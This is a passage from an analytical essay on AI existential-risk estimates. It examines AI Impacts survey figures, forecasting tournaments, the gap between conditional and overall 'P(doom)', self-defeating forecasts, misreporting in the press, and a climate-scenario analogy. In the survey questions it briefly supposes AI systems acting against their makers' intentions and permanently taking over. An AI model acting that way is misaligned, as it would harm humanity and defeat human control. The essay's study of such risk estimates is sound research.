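The most cited survey is older. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in the fall of 2023 on behalf of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. All had published at one of six leading AI venues in the previous year. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024 but had not published the results as of spring 2026.

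One question asked respondents to assume that *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) will exist at some point. HLMI means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divided 100% among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Almost everyone received this question. Each respondent also received one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", none of which assumed HLMI.

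| Outcome | Condition | Time limit | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad impact, such as extinction | HLMI exists at some point | None | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances | None | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from human inability to control advanced AI | None | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances | None | 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

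The first row is relevant to the conditional claim, and the others to overall estimates. The means are well above the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high answers.

The means in the first two rows are hard to reconcile. The first row assumes that HLMI exists, which should raise the probability of catastrophe, or at least not lower it, yet its mean is only 9%, against 16.2% in the second row. If respondents thought HLMI had an 80% chance of ever existing, both means could be right only if the risk were 45% in the remaining futures, where AI never becomes that capable. Weaker AI would then be five times as dangerous as HLMI, which hardly anyone believes.

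The likely cause is the format. A respondent who divides 100% among five outcomes has to take each point for "extremely bad" from another outcome, while a respondent filling in a single blank thinks about only one frightening outcome. The extinction questions also came near the end of the survey, after many respondents had already considered several other dangers. Whatever the cause, the difference in wording had a larger effect than the condition did, and in the opposite direction. We therefore can't divide the second row by the first to learn how likely the researchers thought HLMI was, and doing so with the means would give a probability of 180%.

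### Why a narrower event drew a higher median

In the third row, the median probability of extinction through human inability to control AI was 10%, twice the 5% median for extinction caused by AI advances. This is also odd, since the first is one way the second could happen and therefore cannot be more likely.

Different people answered the two questions, but AI Impacts assigned respondents to them at random. Chance is unlikely to explain the 3.2-point gap between the means, which is about 2.7 times its standard error. The 2022 survey also found medians of 5% and 10%, although with far fewer respondents.

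Psychologists have found similar results when a question names a cause. In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported that people thought a California earthquake that caused a deadly flood was more likely than a deadly flood somewhere in North America. Mentioning the earthquake makes the flood easier to imagine. A question about losing control likewise gives respondents a cause that they would have to think of themselves if asked only about "future AI advances".

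Some respondents may also have answered a conditional question by mistake. They could have taken "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as given and estimated only how likely extinction would then be. Someone who sees a 50% chance of losing control, and a 20% chance of extinction if that happens, should answer 10% but would answer 20% on this reading.

The doubling also makes the difference look larger than it is. People like round numbers, so a median tends to stay at 5% until enough of them change their answers, then jump to 10%. Across the three extinction questions, the share of respondents who gave at least 10% ranged from 41.2% to 51.4%. The highest share must belong to the question about control, because only that question had a median of 10%. A shift of at most about ten percentage points in that share was therefore enough to double the median, while the mean rose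 by only a fifth.

The same habit caused trouble for people betting on the next survey. The prediction market *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (DismalScientist, 2024) pays out if the median for the HLMI question is above 5%, but not if it stays at 5%. Traders had to ask whether the question about control, which had a median of 10%, would count instead.

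The format in which people give a probability can greatly change their answer. In a 2023 experiment, college graduates who answered in percentages gave a median of 5% for extinction by 2100. Others saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was roughly 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower.

Grace, in *FAQ: Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology*, doubts that this undermines the AI Impacts results. A researcher who meant one in a million would probably have entered 0% or 1%, not 5%, and many respondents gave answers well above 5%. Grace also notes that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or somewhat higher numbers, not the much lower ones we would expect if reflection corrected a mistake. These are good reasons to think that the researchers' concern is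 real, but they don't show whether 5% is a better estimate than 2% or 12%.

### What the survey implies about near-certainty

HLMI covers every task, as superintelligence would, but a machine only slightly better and cheaper than people would qualify. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within 30 years. The HLMI question therefore sets a weaker condition than the conditional claim does. It also allows any method of building HLMI, so the answers average over branches B and C.

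The survey still provides some evidence about how many researchers are pessimists. Only about one in ten respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 25% or more, assuming HLMI exists. Suppose someone who answered 25% is 95% sure of catastrophe if HLMI comes from present methods. Even if they think all other methods are perfectly safe, they can put the chance that HLMI comes from present methods at no more than about 26%. So about nine in ten respondents either rejected the conditional claim, at least for AI at the level of HLMI, or thought HLMI would probably need a change of method.

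Researchers' opinions are not decisive. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, had limited exposure to the main concepts of AI safety. This might lead someone to underestimate the danger. In the AI Impacts survey, however, the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5% both for all respondents and for those who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines.

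The survey also did not measure how likely its respondents thought superintelligence was. AI Impacts asked them when HLMI would become feasible, assuming that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". A long worldwide halt to AI research might well count as such a disruption, and HLMI could be feasible without anybody building it. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. When AI Impacts asked other respondents about machines able to do every *occupation*, instead of every task, the date for a 50% chance was 2116. A probability of superintelligence by 2100 taken from these forecasts would therefore be above or below 50% depending on which question it was based on.

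In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compared the researchers' answers with those of 241 AI models. The models answered the question about future AI advances, which set no condition or time limit. The middle 90% of researchers' answers ran from 0% to 70%, so their median of 5% is far from a consensus. The models' 10% adds little independent evidence, because their training text probably includes these surveys.

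### Older surveys of specialists

Since at least 2012, surveys have asked experts to assume that advanced AI exists. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 of four groups of experts, who expected superintelligence to follow within 30 years of high-level machine intelligence. They put the chance that the development would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity at about one in three. This probability is conditional, but "bad" includes far milder outcomes than extinction.

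In 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI surveyed people who work on long-term AI risk, a group much more concerned about the subject than most AI researchers. *Existential risk from AI survey results* reports answers from 44 of the roughly 117 people he contacted. The respondents' median estimate was about 20% that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity had not done enough technical research on AI safety. The median was about 30% for the same outcome happening because AI systems had not done what the people deploying them intended.

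Neither question set a time limit or assumed that anyone would build superintelligence, so both answers are overall estimates. They can't be added together, because a single disaster could have both causes. The second estimate may be higher because AIs might act against their makers' intentions even if humanity had done all the research anyone could reasonably ask for.

A commenter compared these results with a 2008 poll at a conference on global catastrophic risks, where the figure was 5%. That poll asked only about superintelligent AI causing human extinction by 2100. The narrower outcome and the deadline should both lower the answer, but the commenter doubted that they explained a fourfold gap. The commenter suggested a combination of smaller effects, such as random noise and knowing that Bensinger had sent the survey.

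### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Forecasting tournaments give participants more time than surveys do and let them argue with one another. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and brought together superforecasters and experts on various risks. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives their median estimates of the probability of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, which were 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters.

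Tournament participants forecast the same kind of AI catastrophe as the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median AI expert gave it a 12% chance of happening by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it about 2%. Neither estimate was conditional on powerful AI arriving. The tournament's experts therefore gave a higher probability without any condition than the 2026 panel's experts gave assuming rapid progress. As at Harvard, the estimates seem to have depended more on who answered than on what they were asked to assume.

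Later reports can omit this distinction between groups. Saeri and colleagues write that forecasters in the tournament put the probability of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. That cannot be the superforecasters' typical view, because their median for extinction from all causes was 1%.

The tournament did little to bring the two sides closer, so the Forecasting Research Institute organized a longer discussion among 22 people chosen because they disagreed. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the "concerned" group, all experts, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, while the "skeptical" group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%.

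The groups' forecasts for the next 1,000 years were much closer. The concerned participants gave about a 40% chance, and the skeptics about 30%, that AI would do severe harm to humanity, such as extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. Participants with very different P(doom) estimates therefore had fairly similar expectations about the long run.

The concerned group and the skeptics disagreed about how dangerous powerful AI would be, not only about when it would arrive. Suppose the concerned group gave powerful AI a 95% chance of arriving by 2100 and the skeptics gave it 50%. Ignoring catastrophes without powerful AI, the risk given its arrival would be 21% for the concerned group and 0.24% for the skeptics. Their estimates of the chance of arrival would differ by a factor of about two, and their estimates of the danger after arrival by a factor of almost 90. Even if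 the skeptics gave powerful AI only a 10% chance of arriving this century, the two groups' estimates of the danger would still differ by a factor of 17 or 18.

So most of the dispute about 2100 concerns what powerful AI does in the decades after it arrives. The timing of the harm may still matter, because a skeptic might expect AI to displace people slowly over several centuries, which would be too late for the first question but in time for the second. But the second question also covered milder outcomes, so we can't determine how much of the narrowing in the gap came from the longer time limit and how much from the broader range of outcomes.

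The definition of "existential catastrophe" for 2100 was especially strict. It required either human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse in which the population stayed below a million, or world output stayed below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A permanent AI takeover would not count if it left many people alive and a large economy running. If someone expected only a quarter of AI takeovers to meet the definition, an answer of 20% would imply an 80% chance of a takeover.

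### Pooling answers to different questions

AI Impacts gave three versions of its extinction question to different people. To summarize the results together, Grace argues in the methodological *FAQ* that the median researcher puts the chance of extinction or something similar at 5% or more. Grace reasons that a person who gives at least 5% for the next 100 years must give at least 5% for all time, and a person who gives at least 5% for loss of control must give at least 5% for all AI causes together. Pooling narrower questions with a broader one can therefore only understate the answer to the broader one.

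Pooling the answers works as long as respondents are consistent, and the higher answers about losing control suggest that they aren't entirely. But the broadest question alone had a median of 5%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on pooling.

Grace also cites the HLMI question as a check on respondents' views, but the reasoning no longer applies, because a person can give 5% assuming HLMI exists and less than 5% overall. The agreement between the medians is reassuring about how researchers respond to surveys, but it doesn't make the two questions interchangeable.

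When people pool conditional and overall answers, the median can shift sharply if only a few respondents answer a different question. Imagine 100 experts who all think that superintelligence has a 25% chance of being built, with a 40% risk of catastrophe if it is and none otherwise. Their overall estimate is 10%. If 51 of them answer the conditional question and 49 the overall one, the pooled median is 40%. If two people switch from the conditional question to the overall one, the median drops to 10%, even though nobody has changed their mind. The mean only falls from 25.3% to 24.7%.

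### How conditions disappear from reports

According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines when the AI Impacts results came out in January 2024 were versions of the claim that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Three questions had a 5% median. Two were about extinction or disempowerment, and the third was about extremely bad outcomes, assuming HLMI exists. None was only about extinction. The headlines also left out that about half of the researchers gave a lower figure and that some gave far higher ones.

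Writers can choose among several numbers from the same survey. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports the mean from the question with the 100-year limit as a 14.4% extinction risk and places it above a list of individuals' estimates that have no stated limit. It could instead have quoted the mean from the HLMI question, 9%, or from the question about control, 19.4%.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, includes the condition in a short phrase when it reports that 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, "conditional on the development of AI that can outperform humans on all tasks".

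Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) has the same problem. It opens its account of the Delphi study with a one-in-five chance, within five years, of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing mass harm that could kill millions. The experts gave that figure assuming business as usual, and gave lower figures when they assumed new safety measures, but the opening omits this condition. It also doesn't mention that a purely financial loss could count as a catastrophe.

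### Questions that would recover both numbers

A survey could measure the conditional claim and the overall estimate together if each respondent answered a short set of questions about the same period, say until the end of 2070:

1. How likely is it that the first superintelligence comes from present methods, that it comes from substantially different methods or understanding, or that nobody builds one by then? The three answers must add up to 100%.
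2. If it comes from present methods, how likely is an AI catastrophe?
3. If it comes after a change of method, how likely is one?
4. If nobody builds one by then, how likely is a catastrophe from weaker AI?
5. Taking everything into account, how likely is an AI catastrophe?

The organizers would have to define "superintelligence" and "present methods", and ask separately about extinction and permanent loss of control. Answers to the second question estimate P(D | B), and answers to the first four can be combined using the three-branch formula to estimate the overall probability.

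The fifth question lets the organizers check whether a respondent's answers are consistent. Suppose a respondent gives the branches probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, with risks of 20%, 10% and 1%. The total risk is then 11.3%. If the same person answers 5% to the fifth question, the answers are inconsistent, and the organizers could point this out and ask which ones the person wants to change. AI Impacts could not do this with its extinction questions, because each respondent saw only one of them.

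To help separate conditioning from intervening, organizers could also ask how high the risk would be if a careful developer built superintelligence with present methods and everything else were as the respondent expects. Pessimists should give nearly the same answer as they gave to the second question, while many moderates would give a lower one than they gave before.

Finally, the organizers would need to publish each person's answers together, with names removed, because multiplying the median answers doesn't always give the median overall estimate. Suppose three experts put the chance of building superintelligence with present methods at 90%, 20% and 80%, and the risk of catastrophe if somebody does at 10%, 90% and 50%. If there is no risk otherwise, their overall estimates are 9%, 18% and 40%, with a median of 18%. Multiplying the median answers, 80% and 50%, would give 40%.

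## Estimates that depend on what people do

An overall estimate includes a guess about how people will respond to the danger. An observer with no influence can use it unchanged, but someone who wants advice often can't, because the estimate may already include a guess about what that person will do.

The LessWrong post *In partial defence of p(doom)* gives its author's probability of catastrophe as around 80%. Most of the remaining 20% is the chance that the US government prevents anyone from creating superintelligence until people know how to do so safely, and a little is the chance that the author is wrong about everything. If the government accounts for 17 of the 20 points, the author's risk without such a halt is 80/83, or about 96%. If a US official asked how dangerous superintelligence is in order to decide whether to support a halt, 80% would be a misleading answer, because it already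 allows for the possibility that the government acts.

The problem is worse with low estimates because, as Harms objected to Bentham's Bulldog, a low estimate can discourage the action it depends on. Another LessWrong post, a 2026 attack on the term P(doom), describes people who give a low number because they think charging ahead would be extremely dangerous and humanity isn't stupid enough to do it. A listener would think they were saying that nobody needs to slow down.

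One good reply from commenters on the attack is that hardly anybody has enough influence for their own choices to matter. One commenter estimated that the difference between their best and worst future choices would change P(doom) by less than 0.01 percentage points, so they could forecast the outcome much as they would forecast the weather. Others answered that people who reason alike tend to act alike, as voters do, so each should consider what the whole group will do. Either way, the point about influence works only for private estimates, because presidents and company executives read published ones, and their choices can change the odds a lot.

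The other reply is that forecasting differs from deciding. The captain of a high school football team playing top professionals should try everything to win, but would be foolish to expect a victory. A person can likewise work hard to prevent a catastrophe they think likely. This is a fair defense of pessimists against the charge of defeatism. But to choose a play, the captain needs to know the chance of winning with each play rather than the overall chance of winning.

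### Forecasts that change the outcome

Since at least 1954, economists have studied forecasts that affect the outcomes they predict. That year, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can be correct even if people react to it, provided that their reaction changes smoothly with the forecast. The forecaster has to find a figure that will still be right once people have reacted to it.

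A toy model shows how this works for AI. Let r be the risk of catastrophe if somebody builds superintelligence, h the chance of a halt, and p the overall risk that the public believes in. Assume that somebody builds superintelligence unless there is a halt, and that a halt removes all the danger. The true overall risk is then

r × (1 − h).

Suppose r is 90% and fear drives policy, so that the chance of a halt, h, equals the risk the public believes in, p.

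| Risk the public believes in | Chance of a halt | True overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 9% |
| 9% | 9% | 82% |
| 47% | 47% | 47% |

A forecast of 90% defeats itself by frightening people into a halt, and a forecast of 9% defeats itself by reassuring them. The only consistent figure is the one that satisfies p = r × (1 − p), which gives

p = r / (1 + r) = 0.9 / 1.9 ≈ 47%.

In this model, nobody can publish a correct overall estimate above 50%, even if superintelligence is certain to kill everyone. If r is 20%, the consistent overall estimate is 17%. A pessimist who puts r at 100% and a moderate who puts it at 20% differ by 80 percentage points on r, but their consistent overall estimates differ by only 33.

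The public's reaction is probably much weaker than this. Researchers and executives have been giving probabilities of 10% or more since 2023, but there has been no halt. An American experiment on three public policies also found that showing people poll results changed their attitudes to the policies, but telling them the probability that the policies would pass did not. If the chance of a halt is only k times the believed risk, the consistent figure is r / (1 + k × r). With r at 90% and k at 0.1, it is 83%. So for now, a published estimate is unlikely to be self-defeating. The more practical problem is that people who agree that r is 90% can give figures anywhere from 47% to 83% because they disagree about k, which depends on politics.

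If governments reacted to r instead of p, there would be no loop, because how dangerous superintelligence would be doesn't depend on whether people decide to build it. If the public believed that building it carried a 90% risk, they would bring about a halt with 90% probability, and the overall risk would be 9%. Publishing the 9% figure would do no harm as long as people kept basing their decisions on the 90%.

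If people's response changes sharply at some level of believed risk, there may be no forecast that stays correct once people believe it. Suppose governments will order a halt if and only if they believe the risk is at least 20%. Any forecast of 20% or more then makes the true risk zero, and any lower forecast makes it 90%. Jordan (1980) reached a similar conclusion about markets in *On the predictability of economic events*. Even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

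Some forecasts are self-fulfilling. The 2026 critique of P(doom) gives the example of a husband who tells his wife that he sees an 8% chance of divorce within five years. She takes this as a sign that he isn't committed and answers with 14%. He then raises his estimate, and the marriage ends. The same can happen when the leader of a company or country says that rivals will never slow down. Rivals infer that the leader doesn't expect cooperation and so probably doesn't intend to cooperate either.

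Suppose a treaty has an 80% chance of success if each government expects the others to comply, and a 10% chance otherwise. With r still at 90%, the overall risk is 18% in the first case and 81% in the second. If a low published estimate leads governments to expect the treaty to hold, and a high one leads them to expect it to fail, then either figure would prove correct once everybody believed it. Better evidence about AI could not settle which figure is right, because the answer depends on what the governments do.

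### Which number a decision needs

Suppose two advisers both put the overall risk of AI catastrophe at 20%. The first thinks there is only a 25% chance that anyone will build superintelligence, but an 80% risk of catastrophe if someone does. The second is certain that someone will build it and puts the risk at 20%. The only company able to build it asks them whether to go ahead.

If both advisers answer "20%", the company will mistakenly think they agree. The first believes that building would probably cause a catastrophe, and the second believes that it probably wouldn't. The first adviser's 25% was a forecast of whether this company would build. Including it in the answer is like telling the company that building is fairly safe because the company probably won't do it. The advisers should report 80% and 20%, which are the risks if the company builds. If the company had rivals, it would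 also need to know the risk if it held back.

Other decisions use the numbers differently. The table shows how the advisers' overall estimates would change.

| Change | First adviser | Second adviser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| A treaty lowers the chance of building by ten percentage points | 12% | 18% |
| Research lowers the risk if somebody builds by ten percentage points | 17.5% | 10% |
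| Research halves the risk if somebody builds | 10% | 10% |

A donor who can pay for either the treaty campaign or the ten-point research program should choose the campaign on the first adviser's figures and the research on the second's. But if the research would halve the danger, the overall estimate is enough to calculate its benefit, since the result is 10% on both advisers' figures. The overall estimate also suits people who can't affect the outcome. Somebody deciding how much to save for retirement, for example, needs to know how likely a catastrophe is before then, whatever the reason.

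### Better questions

Isaac King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, advised people to give up the term. King's first complaint was that it is ambiguous, so one person can end up arguing about whether language models can reach human level while another argues about whether aligning a superintelligence is hard. King recommended naming the exact event when talking to people who understand probability, and using ordinary language with everyone else, such as "we are gambling with our lives on an unproven technology".

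The first half of this advice is sound. The second avoids false precision, but "AI is very risky" is as ambiguous as P(doom), because a listener can't tell whether the speaker fears the technology or expects a reckless race. A reader of King's post also objected that P(doom) makes the danger sound like a constant of physics when it depends on what we do, though ordinary language can give that impression too.

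The term's defenders value it as a quick test of someone's views. *In partial defence of p(doom)* gives the example of talking to an AI company employee. If the employee gave a figure below 1%, the conversation would cover the basic arguments, but if the figure were 80%, it would be about what people in that job should do. The host of a debate show on AI risk reports that more than a third of the guests give figures below 10% or above 90%. In one debate, Max Tegmark gave a figure above 90% and the policy writer Dean Ball gave one below 0.1%, and the host thought this difference explained most of their disagreement over policy. The test works for such extreme answers but fails in the middle of the range, as the example of the two advisers at 20% shows.

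Yudkowsky dislikes the term "p(doom)" too. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, another LessWrong post, reproduces a thread in which he complains that the number serves as a kind of astrological sign, and that people with the same number may have wildly different models of the world. He says we want an estimate of "action-conditional doom", meaning the risk given what people do. He suggests asking people instead for the minimum policy they think is necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction.

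This question would distinguish our two advisers, because the first would probably name a ban and the second might name better safety testing. The answer can also depend on how much computing power human-level AI needs. One commenter replied that if it needs far more than today's best models, the minimum is a permanent worldwide halt under a treaty that the United States and China enforce jointly. If a training run costing less than $50 million would be enough to build it, the commenter thought that perhaps no policy would work.

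Other commenters found the question hard to answer. It doesn't specify who would carry out the policy, and there may be no single policy that is both necessary and sufficient. "Prevent" is also unclear, because any policy leaves some risk. One commenter compared it to asking in 1920 for the minimum policy that would prevent Germany from invading France in the next 50 years. Another thought these objections were too fussy, because someone who asks how to fix a door wants to hear about the broken hinge, not the probability that a new hinge will work. But when everyone could die, it matters whether a policy leaves a risk of 1% or 40%. Adding a threshold and a date would fix most of these problems. The question could ask, for example, what is the least demanding policy that would bring the risk below 5% by 2070, and which governments would have to carry it out.

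The 2026 critique of P(doom) recommends asking people how their minds have changed. It gives the example of a pessimist who starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favor of human extinction, then learns of a promising alignment technique and moves to 9 to 1. His P(doom) is still 90%, but he has found evidence that divides the odds of extinction by 11. A listener at even odds who had not heard of the technique, and who accepted his reading of it, would move to about 8%. This is a good way to exchange evidence, but it doesn't produce a figure that a government could use.

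*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, from CSET, a technology and security research center at Georgetown University, proposes giving policymakers two numbers, called belief and plausibility. In the standard theory, belief is the weight of evidence that supports a claim, and plausibility is 100% minus the weight that supports its opposite. If 30% of the weight supports catastrophe, 20% supports safety and the rest supports neither, belief in catastrophe is 30% and its plausibility is 80%. The gap shows how much we don't know, which a single probability doesn't show. But both numbers are as ambiguous as P(doom) until the policymaker specifies whether they assume that somebody has built superintelligence.

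### Reporting two figures, or one for each policy

*Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* also makes the proposal that comes closest to distinguishing conditional from overall claims. It proposes that people give at least two figures, one for the risk if we build superintelligence soon, under present conditions and with present techniques, and one for the risk all things considered.

A commenter objected, much as Shlegeris does in his critique of the book, that people won't build superintelligence with present techniques. If so, the first figure might greatly overstate the real danger. The commenter did not object to conditional questions themselves, but expected one person to quote the answer and another to mistake it for a forecast of what will happen.

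Leaving out the first figure to avoid misquotation would lead readers to mistake the overall figure for a measure of how dangerous the technology is, as the company in the example did. It seems better to put both figures in one sentence, along with the probability of the condition, so that they are hard to separate. The pessimist in the earlier example of three branches could write, "I put the risk at 95% if the first superintelligence comes from present methods, which I think is 50% likely, and at 56% overall by 2070." A journalist could still quote only the 95%, but would have to cut the sentence to do so.

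Another commenter in the same discussion prefers to state a risk for each strategy, given some assumption about how AIs turn out. Greenblatt's figures by political will already take this form. Estimates of this kind are the most useful for an official, who can compare options without relying on a guess about which one governments will choose. However, the estimator has to treat each policy as an intervention. A country that agrees to a slowdown is probably more careful in other ways too, which would make the slowdown look more effective than it is.

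### The high-emissions scenario in climate science

Many people have mistaken a conditional climate projection for a forecast. In 2011 researchers published a scenario called RCP8.5, in which the world has no climate policy, coal use grows about fivefold and carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2100. The name refers to the 8.5 watts per square meter of extra heating in that year. Projections based on the scenario showed more than 4°C of warming by the end of the century.

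Many papers and news reports wrongly called this scenario "business as usual". It assumed no climate policy, and its emissions were near the 90th percentile even among scenarios with no such policy. In *On the death of RCP8.5*, Hausfather, Peters and Forster partly blame poor communication between the energy modelers who wrote the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them. Hausfather and Peters (2020) had told researchers in *Emissions*, a commentary in *Nature*, to stop using the worst case as the most likely outcome. Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the ‘business as usual’ story is misleading*, criticized the commentary on the day it appeared.

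Readers can misinterpret an AI estimate in the same two ways, by mistaking a conditional risk for a forecast or one pessimist's figure for the view of experts in general.

Scientists had argued since at least 2001 over whether to attach probabilities to emissions scenarios. According to the *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the UN's climate research panel, one side wanted experts to do it because decision-makers would otherwise invent their own probabilities without training in avoiding bias. The other side thought the future was too uncertain for such numbers to be meaningful. Grubler and Nakicenovic argued in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001) for researching every potential outcome instead of guessing which is most likely. The history of RCP8.5 supports the first side's warning, since its creators gave it no probability and many readers assumed a high one.

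The scenarios that replaced it in 2026 still have no probabilities. Van Vuuren, O’Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, explain that calculating them would require judgments that researchers don't widely share. They do expect people to consider the highest and lowest scenarios less likely than those in between. Their main changes were to lower the top of the range, because such high emissions "have become implausible", and to define the scenarios more clearly by what governments do. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, reports that the new set no longer includes worlds without any climate policy. He estimates the warming by 2100 for each scenario, including these three:

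| Scenario | What governments do | Central estimate | 5–95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Roll back current policies | 3.3°C | 2.6–4.4°C |
| Medium | Keep the policies of 2025 | 2.9°C | 2.2–3.9°C |
| Low | Strengthen policies rapidly | 1.8°C | 1.3–2.7°C |

The table gives the risk under each policy separately. The ranges reflect uncertainty about how the climate would respond to a given set of emissions, and the table does not include a forecast of which policy governments will choose. The scenario names are plainer than "RCP8.5", but "Medium" may lead readers to treat that scenario as the expected future. Its designers warn against calling it the most likely.

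In May 2026 President Trump posted that the high-emissions climate scenario RCP8.5 had been "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, point out that a scenario is not a prediction, so lower emissions do not refute it. They quote the climate scientist Chris Smith, who said that the world had made RCP8.5 implausible by lowering the trajectory of emissions. If governments halt the development of superintelligence, people will probably mock the pessimists too, and the pessimists will be able to answer that their forecasts applied only if superintelligence was built.

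That answer would not prove the pessimists right, however. Current policies lead to about 1.7°C less warming than RCP8.5, but Hausfather and colleagues estimate that only about 0.7°C of this comes from progress in policy and technology, and that most of the rest reflects how unlikely RCP8.5 always was. They say an exact answer is impossible because nobody can observe what would have happened without the progress. They could make an estimate only because researchers had published many other scenarios without climate policy, which averaged about 3.5°C of warming.

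AI researchers have nothing like these climate models. Climate scientists broadly agree on the range of warming to expect from a given path of emissions, so most of their disagreement about warming by 2100 concerns what people will do. For a race at nearly full speed, two co-authors of *AI 2040* estimate the risk at 45% and 90%. If both stated a risk for each policy, an official could see where they disagree but couldn't tell from the estimates which of them to believe.
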